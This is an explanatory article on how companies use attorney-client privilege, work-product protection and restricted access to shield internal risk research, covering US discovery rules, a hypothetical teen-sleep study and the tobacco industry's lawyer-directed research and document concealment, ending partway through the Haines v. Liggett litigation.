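# How companies shield internal risk research through attorney privilege and restricted access

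## What can a court make a company hand over, and what does legal privilege protect?

Companies often study the harm their products may do. Drug makers run trials, car makers run crash tests, and social media companies survey their teenage users. Regulators and people who later sue want the results. Shielding means any practice that keeps such findings from outsiders, such as claiming legal privilege over the research, restricting which employees may see it, controlling the wording of the write-up, or never running the study. Tobacco companies used lawyers for decades to shield their research from the courts. More recently, plaintiffs have accused Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, of something similar, which Meta disputes.

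Most disputes over shielding internal research take place in American courts, which can force a company to disclose far more of its internal documents than courts in most other countries can. Companies there have a broad duty to disclose by default. Privilege is an exception, and a company that claims it must show that it applies.

### Discovery

Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. In federal court, it is governed by *Title V. Disclosures and Discovery (Rules 26-37)* of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Rule 26 lets a party obtain any nonprivileged material that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportional to the needs of the case. The judge weighs the importance of the issues, the money at stake, the burden of the search and which side already has the information. The material need not be admissible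 at trial, so a plaintiff can ask for a preliminary study, an abandoned one, or an email proposing a study.

Rule 34 lets an opposing party request documents, recordings and data in any medium, even if the company must first translate the data into a usable form. The company has 30 days to respond, and if it objects, it must state whether it is withholding anything. An officer or agent must answer written questions under oath, using whatever information is available to the company, and opposing lawyers can question employees in person. If the company disobeys a discovery order, the judge may treat the disputed facts as proved, strike its defences or enter judgment against it.

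A company can give a study to its opponent in a lawsuit without making it public. A judge who finds good cause can order the parties to reveal confidential research only in a specified way, or to file it in sealed envelopes. A plaintiff's lawyer may therefore work for years with a document that the public never sees.

### Attorney-client privilege

Courts usually define attorney-client privilege with a list of eight elements that goes back to the evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore. The D.C. Superior Court's *District of Columbia v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025) contains a typical version. Under these elements, a client who communicates in confidence with a lawyer acting as a lawyer, in order to get legal advice, can permanently refuse to disclose the communication and can stop the lawyer from disclosing it, unless the client waives the protection. The party that claims the privilege must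 prove that it applies.

Privilege applies only if every element is present. A researcher who emails test results to a product manager and copies in a lawyer has not asked for legal advice, so copying the lawyer does not make the email privileged. A lawyer who suggests a better launch date is giving business advice, which is not privileged either. Software does not count as a lawyer. According to EDRM's *Privilege*, a page from an electronic-discovery organisation, Judge Rakoff held in *U.S. v. Heppner* that a set of AI-generated documents was neither privileged nor work product, partly because there was no direction from a lawyer.

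With a corporation, it is less obvious who the client is. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). In 1976 accountants found that a foreign subsidiary of Upjohn, a drug manufacturer, had paid foreign officials to win business. Upjohn's general counsel sent a confidential questionnaire to its foreign managers, and he and outside lawyers interviewed them and some 33 other officers and employees. The tax authorities then demanded the questionnaires and the interview notes. An appeals court held that the privilege covered only the "control group", the senior people who would direct the company's response to the legal advice. It feared that a wider privilege would create a broad "zone of silence".

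The Supreme Court rejected that test. It reasoned that ordinary employees can create legal problems for a company and often hold the facts that its lawyers need. It found the communications privileged because employees had made them to company counsel, at the direction of their superiors, so that the company could get legal advice. The employees knew that purpose, the questions concerned their own duties, and the company had kept the answers confidential. The Court declined to lay down a general rule, although Chief Justice Burger wanted one for the sake of certainty. The Court's main justification, that privilege encourages candour with lawyers, is open to argument, and a later section discusses it.

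*Upjohn* also set the limit on privilege that matters most for risk research. Privilege protects a communication, but the underlying facts, including the events, data and results discussed in it, remain open to discovery. The Court quoted a Wisconsin decision: "a party cannot conceal a fact merely by revealing it to his lawyer." The tax authorities could still ask the managers about the payments, and they had already interviewed about 25 of the employees on a list that Upjohn supplied. Questioning employees was slower than reading the lawyers' file, but the Court did not consider convenience a good enough reason to open the file.

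The managers in *Upjohn* remembered what they had paid, but nobody remembers a laboratory result or survey finding in full. In the case of a safety study, the rule that privilege protects communications but not facts therefore helps an opponent only to the extent that usable data exist outside the lawyer's file.

### Work product

Work product is material prepared because of expected or pending litigation. The Supreme Court created the protection in *Hickman v. Taylor* (1947), and Rule 26(b)(3) now states it. A consultant's or an employee's document can qualify even if it isn't a communication with a lawyer. The protection is weaker than privilege because an opponent can obtain the material by showing a substantial need for it and no way to get a substantial equivalent without undue hardship.

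Even then, the judge must protect the lawyer's own conclusions and theories. Robert McDermott, a lawyer for the cigarette maker R.J. Reynolds, notes in *The Assault on the Attorney-Client Privilege and Work Product Doctrine* (2002) that most American jurisdictions treat this "opinion" work product as absolutely privileged. The court in *Upjohn* did not go quite that far. It required a far stronger showing than ordinary need to obtain a lawyer's notes of what witnesses told him.

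The hard question is usually whether a company created a document because it reasonably anticipated litigation or for ordinary business purposes. The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Ohio, applied this test in *In re FirstEnergy Corporation* (2025). FirstEnergy, a power utility, had hired law firms to investigate its part in an alleged bribery scheme after prosecutors unsealed a complaint against a state legislator. Shareholders sought the results, and the trial judge ordered the company to produce them because it had also used them to make business and employment decisions. The appeals court vacated the order, holding that protection depends on whether the company sought legal advice, not on how it later used that advice.

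This rule favors companies because it lets them act on an investigation and still keep it confidential. But FirstEnergy's lawyers began their work after criminal charges were already public. Routine product research done when no lawsuit is expected has a much weaker claim to protection.

### Documents with two purposes

Much of the communication between researchers and lawyers has both legal and commercial purposes, and courts disagree about how important the legal purpose must be for privilege to apply. *The Purpose, A Purpose?*, a note by the law firm Perkins Coie on the Ninth Circuit's *In re Grand Jury* (2022), ranks three tests. Under the loosest, a document qualifies if someone made it "because of" anticipated litigation. A stricter test requires legal advice to be *a* primary purpose of the communication, and the strictest requires it to be *the* primary purpose. The Ninth Circuit,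 the appeals court for California and neighbouring states, rejected the "because of" test for attorney-client privilege and did not choose between the other two. The D.C. Circuit had chosen the "a primary purpose" test in 2014, in a case about a corporate internal investigation.

The Supreme Court agreed to review the Ninth Circuit's decision but dismissed the case in 2023 without deciding it, so the same email can be privileged in one federal court but not in another. At the hearing, the Justices had appeared worried that companies could abuse the looser test, according to a commentary on the legal site JD Supra.

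Judges often decide line by line which parts of a document are privileged. A magistrate judge in the Northern District of California did this in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), a copyright suit over pirated works. After reading one internal Meta document, he upheld the redactions over entries by company lawyers, which contained legal advice, but rejected those over entries by an employee who was not a lawyer. That employee had changed the document's status to "LEGAL_REVIEW", but what followed was the routine application of a business compliance policy.

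### One invented safety study

A hypothetical company runs a messaging app, and its product team asks a staff researcher whether late-night notifications reduce teenagers' sleep. She switches them off for half of 2,000 volunteers and finds that the other half sleep 40 minutes less a night. She writes a results memo to the head of product and copies a company lawyer. The lawyer replies that a sentence beginning "we have known for a year" could count as an admission in a consumer-protection suit, and that the title is too long. The researcher deletes the sentence, shortens the title and circulates the revised memo. Executives then see ten slides, one of which gives the legal department's view of the risk of a lawsuit.

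Whether each item is protected depends on the reason for the study. The right-hand column shows what would apply if a lawsuit was already pending and the lawyers ordered the study to prepare the defence.

| Item | Product team ordered the study | Lawyers ordered it for a pending lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | Not privileged | Existing app records: not privileged. Data gathered for the defence: disputed, with a claim to work product |
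| Results memo | Not privileged, despite the copy to a lawyer | Probably work product; also privileged if the researcher wrote it so that the lawyers could advise |
| Lawyer's comments | Legal point privileged; remark about the title not | Privileged, and opinion work product |
| Revised memo | Circulated text not privileged; marked-up drafts disputed | Disputed if the product team also wanted it |
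| Slides | Nine not privileged; company may redact the legal one | Disputed, slide by slide |

When the product team orders the study, the plaintiff can get the 40-minute figure whatever the lawyer does. The plaintiff can request the data and the memo, and can ask the researcher under oath what she found. The plaintiff can also compare the two memos and see that a sentence was removed, although the lawyer's reason for objecting to it stays privileged. The harder question is whether the company must produce the marked-up draft. It went to a lawyer for comment, so it looks like a request for advice, but most of its text is ordinary reporting. A judge would probably order the company to produce most of it if legal advice has to be *the* primary purpose, but might not if it only has to be *a* primary purpose.

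Showing the legal slide to the executives responsible does not by itself destroy confidentiality, though sending the deck to an advertising agency might. In *Upjohn*, the Supreme Court recognised that legal advice is of little use until it reaches the employees who must apply it.

When the lawyers order the study, the plaintiff has to argue that she needs it. She can reasonably argue that no substantial equivalent exists, because any experiment she ran herself would lack the company's users and records. Her position is worse if the lawyers hire an outside consultant who will not testify. Rule 26(b)(4)(D) then ordinarily bars her from using written questions or a deposition to discover even the *facts* the consultant knows, unless she shows exceptional circumstances. This may be the strongest lawful protection in the rules for risk research. It covers only work done in anticipation of litigation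 or for trial, and a company that would have run the same study anyway will struggle to show that the study qualifies.

### Claiming privilege and testing the claim

Under Rule 26(b)(5), a company that withholds a document as privileged must expressly claim the privilege and describe the document in enough detail for the other side to assess the claim. Companies usually do this with a privilege log, a list of the withheld documents with the ground for withholding each, although the rules do not prescribe one by name, as the law firm Arnold & Porter's *New Privilege Log Rules Are Here* (2025) points out. For the marked-up draft, the entry might give the date, the researcher, the lawyer and the words "request for legal advice on draft research memo". Even from an entry that brief, the plaintiff learns that a study exists. Since 1 December 2025, the parties have had to discuss at the start of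 discovery when and how they will provide this information. Bloomberg Government's *Federal Rules Changes Run the Gamut* reports that one concern behind the change was the trouble caused by logs that arrive just before the deadline.

Companies that produce millions of pages sometimes hand over privileged documents by mistake. A clawback is a demand for the return of a mistakenly produced document that the company says is privileged. The recipient must promptly return, sequester or destroy the document and may not use it until the judge rules, but may submit it to the judge under seal. According to a guide from Florida Justice, the company keeps the privilege if it took reasonable steps to prevent the mistake and acted promptly to correct it, and a federal judge can order in advance that disclosure will not forfeit the privilege.

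A judge may settle a privilege dispute by reading the documents privately, which is called in camera review. A party challenging privilege who wants this review in order to prove crime or fraud must first meet the threshold set by the U.S. Supreme Court in *United States v. Zolin* (1989). In that case, tax investigators wanted a judge to listen to two tapes of conversations between the Church of Scientology and its lawyers. The Supreme Court rejected the lower court's rule that proof of wrongdoing must come from evidence independent of the conversations. The challenger needs only enough facts for a reasonable person to believe in good faith that the review *may* reveal evidence of crime or fraud. The judge then has discretion over whether to conduct the review, and weighs the volume of material, its importance and the likely result.

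The bar for a judge's private review is deliberately low because such review intrudes less than disclosure to an opponent. In an earlier order in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), the trial judge called the bar "relatively low" and ordered Meta to submit the disputed documents. *Zolin* also lets the party challenging the privilege meet that bar with any lawfully obtained evidence that no court has held privileged. The Church objected that litigants would seek out disaffected employees, but the Court was not persuaded. Under California's evidence code, by contrast, a state judge generally cannot demand the contested communication in order to rule on the privilege claim.

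Waiver is the loss of privilege through the holder's own conduct. The holder waives privilege by telling an outsider the substance of the advice or by relying on the advice as a defence. The D.C. Superior Court held that speaking publicly about the same topic does not waive privilege unless the speaker discloses a specific protected communication. A waiver extends to undisclosed material on the same subject only where fairness requires it to correct a misleading impression. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2006) adopted this principle when it drafted the federal rule.

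### The duty to keep evidence

A litigation hold is the duty to preserve relevant material once a lawsuit is pending or reasonably expected. Spoliation is the destruction or irreversible alteration of evidence that a party should have preserved. If the researcher saves her revised memo over the only copy of the original while a suit is pending, the company could face a spoliation claim.

Under Rule 37(e), the penalty for losing electronic records depends on the company's intent. If the company failed to take reasonable steps to preserve the information, it cannot be recovered, and the loss harms the other side, the judge may order only the measures needed to cure the harm. The judge must find that the company *intended* to deprive its opponent of the information before presuming that it was unfavourable to the company, telling the jury to presume so, or ending the case.

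Anticipation of litigation triggers both the duty to preserve evidence and work-product protection. A company that claims work product for a memo written in March will have trouble arguing that it had no reason to preserve anything then. The duty applies only to information that already exists, so it does not require anyone to run a study.

### The crime-fraud exception

A client loses the privilege by using legal advice to further a crime or a fraud. Advice about past wrongdoing stays privileged, because much of a lawyer's job is defending people who may have done wrong. In *Kadrey*, the magistrate judge refused to apply this crime-fraud exception to a document the plaintiffs sought, because Meta had created it after the alleged distribution of pirated works ended.

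In the Ninth Circuit, a party invoking the crime-fraud exception to privilege must prove that the client was committing or planning a crime or fraud when it sought the lawyer's help with it, and that the communications were closely enough related to that wrong and served to advance it. Courts in the District of Columbia ask whether the client consulted the lawyer for help with a crime or fraud and then misused the help. They also extend the exception to other misconduct "fundamentally inconsistent with the basic premises of the adversary system". That wording could cover a lawyer's instruction to alter research even where no statute forbids it, and courts have disagreed about applying it to Meta.

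The required strength of proof also varies. In *Zolin*, the Supreme Court left the question open and acknowledged that its older phrase, "prima facie case", had caused confusion. Courts in the District of Columbia require probable cause, meaning facts that would lead a reasonable and prudent person to believe that the communications furthered the wrong. In civil cases, the Ninth Circuit has required a preponderance of the evidence since 2007, meaning more likely than not. A judge who finds probable cause makes the documents available but does not find that the company committed a crime, a fraud or any other wrong.

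Privilege rules differ outside the United States. In England, a 2003 Court of Appeal decision, *Three Rivers (No 5)*, limits legal advice privilege to lawyers' communications with employees whom the company has authorised to seek and receive that advice, which is close to the control-group test that *Upjohn* rejected. The EU's Court of Justice confirmed in *Akzo Nobel* in 2010 that a company's exchanges with its in-house lawyers are not privileged in the European Commission's competition investigations.

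## How did tobacco companies put lawyers in charge of health research?

From the mid-1960s until about 1990, lawyers for the American cigarette companies selected and paid for research on smoking and health, and sometimes tried to conceal it. They did some of this work through the Council for Tobacco Research, which the companies jointly funded, and some within individual companies. Leaked papers from one company, Brown & Williamson, show the methods in detail.

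The lawyers tried to hide existing results, steered which studies scientists ran, and recruited scientists to testify for the industry. Only the first required privilege, because a study that is never run produces no results to withhold, and a friendly witness has to speak in public to be useful.

### The Council for Tobacco Research

On 4 January 1954, after several studies linking smoking to disease drew wide publicity, the major cigarette makers other than Liggett published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in many newspapers. They pledged to support research "into all phases of tobacco use and health" and to form a joint research committee. They said a scientist of national repute would run it, advised by a board of scientists with no stake in the industry. The committee became the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964. In 1970 the companies' trade association, the Tobacco Institute,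 was still telling the public that the industry supported "totally independent research" and that "the findings are not secret".

Mark Gehan's *Report of Special Master* (1997), written for Minnesota's lawsuit against the tobacco industry, describes in detail how the Council worked. Gehan examined the companies' privilege claims for the court and heard evidence from both sides. His conclusions concern whether certain documents could stay privileged, not whether the companies were liable.

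The Council made grants to university scientists rather than doing its own research, and its Scientific Advisory Board scored and ranked their applications. Between 1954 and 1996 it gave about $282 million to some 1,100 scientists, including three Nobel Prize winners. Grantees could publish what they found, and some reported links between smoking and lung cancer or emphysema. Reports by the US Surgeon General or his advisers cited more than 250 of their articles. Gehan concluded that the companies had rebutted the charge that the board's grants were meant as cover for the industry or produced false or irrelevant research.

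Industry scientists were more critical. Liggett's research director complained in 1967 that most of the Council's projects had only a peripheral connection to tobacco use. In 1974 Lorillard's research director, Alexander Spears, told his chief executive that the industry had chosen its joint research programmes for purposes such as public relations and "position for litigation", rather than to meet specific scientific goals. Spears and Gehan may both have been right, because a sponsor can benefit from funding sound science on a subject that poses no threat to it. Gehan left for trial the question of whether the grants satisfied each company's duty to investigate its own product.

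From 1978 to 1982, the Council's lawyers reviewed proposals in its ordinary grant process for research on how nicotine affects the central nervous system. The Council's witnesses said that the lawyers were giving advice on antitrust law, a long-standing concern for a body run jointly by competitors. In 1978 Sheldon Sommers, who chaired the advisory board, complained that he could not understand the legal advice he was getting and jokingly proposed a new name, the "Council for Legally Permitted Tobacco Research". The nicotine review began that year and may have prompted the joke. Ten years later he testified that he would have resigned if he had known of any company involvement in the board's approval of grants.

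### Projects that lawyers selected

The lawyers had much more control over a separate set of grants called special projects, which the Council administered from about 1966 until 1990. Litigation lawyers chose studies because they might help the companies in court, before Congress or with regulators. The Council's scientific director had to agree that each study had scientific merit, but the Scientific Advisory Board did not review it. The Council paid the researchers out of a separate budget, and the lawyers later decided whether to continue the funding. Gehan concluded that the projects ran entirely under the direction of the Committee of Counsel and noted that the companies had essentially admitted this.

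The Committee of Counsel was made up of the companies' top in-house lawyers, and outside law firms helped them. Stuart Taylor writes in *Tobacco Lawyers and the Case For Cover-up Reform* that in 1964 the committee took over the search for seemingly independent scientists who could do research and testify. British tobacco scientists who visited the American industry that year called the lawyers "the most powerful group in the smoking and health situation". They reported that the committee set policy on research and public relations as well as legal matters. It answered directly to the company presidents and cleared papers such as the annual report of the Council's scientific director.

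In *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.* (2006), the US government's fraud case against the companies, federal judge Kessler found that a second group, the Ad Hoc Committee, often managed the projects. The committee included in-house lawyers, trial lawyers and representatives from public relations and research, and it made long-range plans for research and for finding witnesses. SourceWatch's wiki page *CTR Special Projects* reproduces the relevant passages from the final findings.

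In a letter of January 1966, John Russell, an outside lawyer, told the president of Lorillard that the lawyers and the Council's staff were reviewing the industry's research to develop "some sort of a master plan". He divided research into "adversary needs" (such as litigation and hearings in Congress), "defensive needs", and basic research. The Council would fund some projects, and others would be funded from accounts the lawyers held.

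Kessler put the companies' total payments into the Council's special projects fund at $18.27 million between 1966 and October 1990. R.J. Reynolds contributed $6.03 million, Philip Morris $5.84 million, Brown & Williamson $2.57 million and Lorillard $1.64 million, with much smaller sums from Liggett and American Tobacco. The fund was much smaller than the Council's ordinary programme, which handled $282 million, but individual researchers could receive large sums from it. According to SourceWatch, a March 1988 list shows that researcher Theodor Sterling's company had received about $2.5 million for six special projects since July 1981, roughly a seventh of everything the companies paid into the fund.

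SourceWatch also says the industry diverted studies likely to incriminate smoking into special projects, so that privilege would keep the results from the public. A plaintiff alleged the same in *Haines v. Liggett Group*, an earlier lawsuit. But Gehan found that the companies claimed no privilege over the results of special projects and that many of the researchers published. He saw no evidence that anyone had used the projects to suppress findings, and concluded that the lawyers had chosen them for their "favorable prospects". Projects chosen this way would seldom produce results that the companies wanted to hide.

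Gehan and Kessler differ on how free the researchers were. Gehan quoted sworn statements from six researchers who said nobody had interfered with their work. One added that he had never shown the industry a draft. Kessler found that the companies could see some papers before the scientists submitted them to journals or regulators, and that funding gave the companies some influence over what the scientists published. Practice may have varied among researchers. Kessler's finding deserves more weight because she ruled nine years later, after a full trial, while the six statements came from researchers the companies had put forward.

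Readers could hardly tell special projects from the Council's independently reviewed grants. Researchers were supposed to acknowledge support as a "Special Project" of the Council, but Gehan doubted that anyone outside the industry would understand the label. Readers would assume that the supposedly neutral board had sponsored the work. Kessler found that the Tobacco Institute went further and quoted scientists in press releases as independent without disclosing that they had been paid through lawyers' accounts or special projects.

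The 1995 study *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* was more critical of how the industry chose outside projects. Based on leaked and other internal papers, it concluded that scientific merit played little role in the selection, in sharp contrast to the industry's public statements about its review process. This is compatible with the scientific director's check, because a project could meet a minimum standard of merit and still be funded because of what a lawyer hoped to do with it.

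### Witnesses and the law firms' accounts

Money from the lawyers' special accounts went through law firms. According to SourceWatch, Special Account No. 3 funded an office where doctors analysed medical literature for litigation. Special Account No. 4 paid the fees and expenses of expert witnesses and consultants from 1969 to 1989, and Special Account No. 5 usually handled larger amounts. Jacob, Medinger & Finnegan ran Account No. 4 until 1986, when Shook, Hardy & Bacon took it over and told the companies' general counsels to expect larger requests for "witness development expenses". These accounts were separate from the Council's fund, so the $18.27 million does not include everything the companies spent on lawyer-directed research.

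The lawyers were careful about what they wrote down. At a meeting in January 1978, they advised attendees to raise questions about Account No. 4 by telephone and not to discuss its details in writing. If a company did not answer a letter by a given date, the lawyers would assume it consented. The following month, William Shinn of Shook, Hardy & Bacon wrote to the general counsels to recommend new projects. He stressed "the importance of developing witnesses" and reminded them not to keep notes on the subject.

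Later that year Robert Seligman, a Philip Morris executive, recorded Shinn's account of the Council's purpose. Shinn said the industry had set it up as a "shield" in 1954, that it had supplied spokesmen for congressional hearings and technical information for trials, and that the money spent on it gave the companies a basis for introducing witnesses.

Much of this was ordinary trial preparation. In February 1986, for example, lawyers from five firms met to prepare for testimony about addiction and began by assessing how the plaintiffs' experts had performed in two recent cases. Any company facing lawsuits may pay experts and study its opponents' experts. But people who read about the same scientists in Tobacco Institute press releases could not ask who had paid them, as opposing lawyers can in court.

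### Studies the companies avoided

Tobacco companies also steered research by avoiding some questions. In 1968 Helmut Wakeham, the research director at Philip Morris, wrote of a "gentlemans agreement" among the companies not to do biological experiments on tobacco smoke in their own laboratories. He suspected that some competitors were breaking it. In a 1970 memo, D.G. Felton, a senior scientist at British American Tobacco, wrote that one of them, R.J. Reynolds, suddenly reorganised and closed its biology section after the president of Philip Morris complained to his counterpart at Reynolds about its biological studies. People in the industry later called this the "mouse house" incident.

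In April 1980 Seligman sent Spears a list of possible research topics for the industry and a second list headed "Subjects To Be Avoided". The second list included developing new tests for whether a substance causes cancer and any attempt "to relate human disease to smoking".

The companies denied that their lack of in-house research had an improper motive. Edwin Jacob, the Council's longtime lawyer, said they expected critics to give them no credit for favourable results and to exaggerate unfavourable ones. If they worked only in their own laboratories, critics would also accuse them of half-hearted work or of suppressing results. They therefore thought it more effective to fund outside scientists chosen by an independent board. That is a plausible reason to have outsiders do the research that the industry meant to publish, but it doesn't explain why the president of Philip Morris would object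 to experiments in a competitor's laboratory.

Gehan had seen no evidence that the companies did significant research of their own outside the Council, and he thought this was unlikely to be a coincidence. But scientists and executives wrote these documents, so the documents do not show that lawyers made or enforced the agreement.

### Hiding research at Brown & Williamson

Brown & Williamson, the third-biggest American cigarette maker, had a problem its competitors did not, because it belonged to the same group as British American Tobacco (BAT). BAT's scientists in Europe were running biological experiments and tended to be blunt about the results. Brown & Williamson helped pay for that research and received reports on it.

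Most of the evidence about how the company's lawyers responded comes from a leak. In May 1994, an anonymous sender delivered 4,000 pages of the company's papers to Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco, according to the publisher's page for *The Cigarette Papers*, a later book by Glantz, Bero and colleagues. In July 1995, the medical journal *JAMA* published a series of studies based on those papers, others obtained from Congress, and the private papers of a former BAT officer. The opening article, *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry* (1995), introduced the series as an account of how the industry avoided product liability suits, what it understood about nicotine addiction, and how it manipulated research.

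*Lawyer control of internal scientific research to protect against products liability lawsuits* (Hanauer, Bero and colleagues, 1995) examined how the lawyers had dealt with internal science, using all the material available to the researchers, including confidential research reports and memos between industry lawyers. It found that the lawyers had taken steps to control the language scientists used about smoking and health, to bring all potentially damaging scientific documents under privilege or work-product protection, to remove "deadwood" documents, and to insulate Brown & Williamson from damaging findings elsewhere in the BAT group. The researchers avoided adding their own selection bias by reviewing everything available, but they could not correct for the choices of whoever copied the papers. The study is good evidence of what particular lawyers wrote, but much weaker evidence of how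 often anyone followed their advice.

Tobacco lawyers had worried about the wording of research documents since at least 1970. That year, David Hardy of Shook, Hardy & Bacon wrote to Brown & Williamson's general counsel about the minutes of a 1969 BAT research conference in Germany, which mentioned the possibility that smoke caused lung cancer, emphysema and bronchitis. Hardy doubted that an average juror would accept the distinctions the company would need to explain such statements. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Firm Sought to Cull Studies as 'Deadwood'* (1994), he warned that documents seeming to admit that cigarettes cause disease "would likely be fatal to the defense".

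In two 1979 memos, J. Kendrick Wells, a lawyer at Brown & Williamson, proposed sending incoming research reports through the company's law department so that the company could claim they had been produced for litigation. Gehan quoted a November 1979 memo in which Wells proposed that BAT send its papers over without separating those meant for litigation from the rest.

The plan was weak because it did not separate reports prepared for litigation from ordinary research. A BAT scientist who measured tumours in mice for a research programme was not doing it for the American lawyer who would later receive the report, so the report had a weak claim to be work product. Sending it to the law department changed where it was filed and let the company label it work product. The label could still be useful, because an opponent who had not read the report would find it hard to show that the label was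 wrong.

Wells later wanted lawyers involved before there was a report to label. In a June 1984 memo, he called for direct lawyer involvement in all of BAT's smoking and health activities, "from conception through every step", according to *Act III, Scene 1*, part of a website by the American documentary series FRONTLINE. The same year, he described BAT scientists and consultants as a difficult problem if they believed that smoking had been proved to cause disease.

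Wells also edited scientific text, revising a company paper on smoking and health by hand and writing out his reasons for the changes. FRONTLINE judged that by the time he finished, the paper was no more than a public relations exercise. Such editing can do more lasting harm to later discovery than a privilege claim. A judge can overrule the claim and release the document, but if the document was edited this way, it will contain only the softened wording unless an earlier draft survives.

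On 17 January 1985, Wells wrote in a memo that he had marked existing company reports on "behavioral and biological studies" with an X and had advised Earl Kohnhorst, the vice president for research, to have them pulled, boxed and stored in the basement. The company would then consider shipping them to BAT in England. As quoted in FRONTLINE's *Act III, Scene 2*, Wells suggested that Kohnhorst describe the work to his staff as an effort to remove "deadwood", and that nobody in the department make "any notes, memos or lists".

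The "deadwood" papers included records from Project Janus, a secret BAT programme of biological research in Germany that ran from 1965 to 1978. Its experiments confirmed that mice painted with tobacco tar developed tumours. Experts on legal ethics told the Los Angeles Times that the memo was suspicious, partly because a company has no obvious reason to ship worthless papers overseas instead of throwing them away. The memo does not show whether the boxes ever left Kentucky. The company refused to say whether it had followed Wells's advice, and its spokesman said it could not discuss stolen documents covered by attorney-client privilege.

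By February 1986 Wells was trying to keep new findings from reaching the company. He objected to one BAT project on how the lungs retain smoke particles because "such data could be used by the plaintiff", and he drew up a list of projects to exclude. He told the company's scientists to stop requesting status reports on all but the most vital of the other research. They would instead receive about half a page on each project twice a year. Wells worried that even these summaries could serve as "road maps for a plaintiff's lawyer".

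This last arrangement partly hid the data and partly kept Brown & Williamson from knowing it. The data still existed at BAT in Europe, but Brown & Williamson would have less in its own files to hand over, and its employees would have less to tell an opposing lawyer. The company's own scientists also learned less about the product they were working on.

The Los Angeles Times identified 50 liability claims against Brown & Williamson in the 1980s and reached the lawyers in 49 of them. None had obtained significant internal documents before a judge dismissed the case or the plaintiff gave up. Wells's plans may not explain this, because the company also fought discovery in other ways. When a shipyard worker with lung cancer asked about its research on smoking and health, the company objected that phrases such as "the health consequences of cigarette smoking" were vague and unintelligible.

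### Was Brown & Williamson typical?

Papers from other companies contain similar ideas. In 1969 Murray Senkus, the research director at R.J. Reynolds, told his legal department that if it became necessary for the defence of lawsuits, "we will promptly remove all such reports from our files". When his memo was introduced at the Minnesota trial, the Associated Press reported that no testimony or document presented that day suggested anyone had removed the reports. A U.S. Department of Justice court filing quotes a September 1985 memo recommending a full review of research files at BAT's laboratory because of their "potential impact in any law suit".

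Guardino and Daynard searched more broadly for *Tobacco industry lawyers as "disease vectors"* (2007), using an online archive of formerly secret industry documents, court transcripts, legal cases and articles from legal and medical databases. They found that company lawyers had vetted in-house research and told scientists not to publish potentially damaging results. The lawyers had also gauged and tried to influence what company scientists believed. Guardino and Daynard judged that these activities had little or nothing to do with the practice of law.

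Their study extends the evidence beyond one company and one leak. But because they searched for lawyers' involvement in research, their examples don't show what share of lawyers or studies was involved. They also wrote as advocates of stricter oversight of the legal profession.

In *Analysis of British American Tobacco's questionable use of privilege*, LeGresley and Lee (2016) compared 63 documents with recognised legal definitions of privilege and judged 49 per cent of the claims inappropriate. They found the documents by searching an archive for inconsistent privilege claims and for copies of documents that BAT had withheld from visitors to its document depository in Guildford, England. The rate among everything BAT withheld could be quite different, because the sample included only documents they could find and read, and they had searched partly for inconsistent claims.

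### The companies' explanation

The companies said that their lawyers were coordinating a defence to real lawsuits. At least one major cigarette maker had continuously faced a smoking and health suit, beginning with *Lowe v. R.J. Reynolds*, filed in March 1954. The cases repeatedly raised the same issues, and from the 1950s federal agencies and Congress were considering rules on advertising, warnings and tar. The companies' lawyers therefore met, exchanged material and looked for experts together. Gehan accepted that this joint defence existed and that the law protected confidential communications within it.

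The tobacco industry fought off about 150 lawsuits in the 1980s, and Wells feared that large damage awards would lead Congress to create a compensation fund financed by cigarette profits. McDermott, the R.J. Reynolds lawyer, argues that the industry's opponents deliberately chose the courts as the place to do it severe financial harm. A company in that position would be foolish not to let its lawyers look for experts and follow the medical literature. From 1971 to 1983 the Council ran a computerised library of published studies for the trial lawyers, and Gehan found nothing misleading or improper in that.

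The explanation fits the hiring of witnesses best. It also accounts for special projects, but not for letting readers believe that an independent board had reviewed them. It fits badly with Wells's proposal to send litigation and non-litigation documents through the same channel without distinguishing them. People inside the industry also saw the difference. A handwritten note from Lorillard's files, dated April 1978, complains that the industry had "again abdicated" the direction of its research to the lawyers, with almost no involvement from its scientists or business managers.

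Constant litigation also let tobacco companies extend the work-product argument to nearly any health study, since a company that always expects another smoking lawsuit can say the study was prepared with litigation in mind. But such a company also has a continuing duty to preserve evidence. Brown & Williamson could hardly claim in 1979 that BAT's reports were material for its lawsuits and then treat the Janus studies as deadwood in 1985, when claims were still coming in.

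## How were the tobacco documents finally forced out?

Few of the documents described above reached a courtroom before the mid-1990s. In all its lawsuits before 1994, Brown & Williamson handed over 1,350 pages, and Philip Morris about 140,000. By 1998 the two companies together had produced more than ten million. These figures come from *Decades of Deceit* (1999) by Ciresi, Walburn and Sutton, lawyers who represented the State of Minnesota and a health insurer against the industry. It is the fullest account of the fight over the documents, though a partisan one. McDermott, the R.J. Reynolds lawyer, covers much of the same history from the industry's side.

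The jury in an early case, *Lartigue v. R.J. Reynolds*, found for the companies in 1960. The trial judge was sure the jurors had decided that smoking wasn't proved to have caused the plaintiff's cancer, and the appeals court remarked that a manufacturer is not "an insurer against the unknowable". Reynolds had in its files a 1953 survey by one of its scientists, Claude Teague, who concluded that clinical studies tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. Ciresi and colleagues believe the survey would surely have changed the verdict. That is hard to know, because Teague was reviewing published studies that the plaintiff could also cite. But the survey would have made it much harder for Reynolds to argue that the company could not have foreseen the danger.

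### Haines v. Liggett Group

In the 1980s a group of law firms in New Jersey brought several cases on behalf of smokers. In one of them, *Cipollone v. Liggett Group*, a pretrial ruling released thousands of pages of confidential industry papers for the first time. In a companion case, *Haines v. Liggett Group*, the plaintiff sought documents that the companies said were privileged.

Judge H. Lee Sarokin privately reviewed documents from a set of 1,500. In 1992 he found a prima facie case of crime or fraud, meaning enough evidence to support the allegation unless the tobacco companies rebutted it. He wrote that the industry "may be the king of concealment and disinformation" and concluded that the companies had deliberately used privilege to keep unwelcome research from the public.

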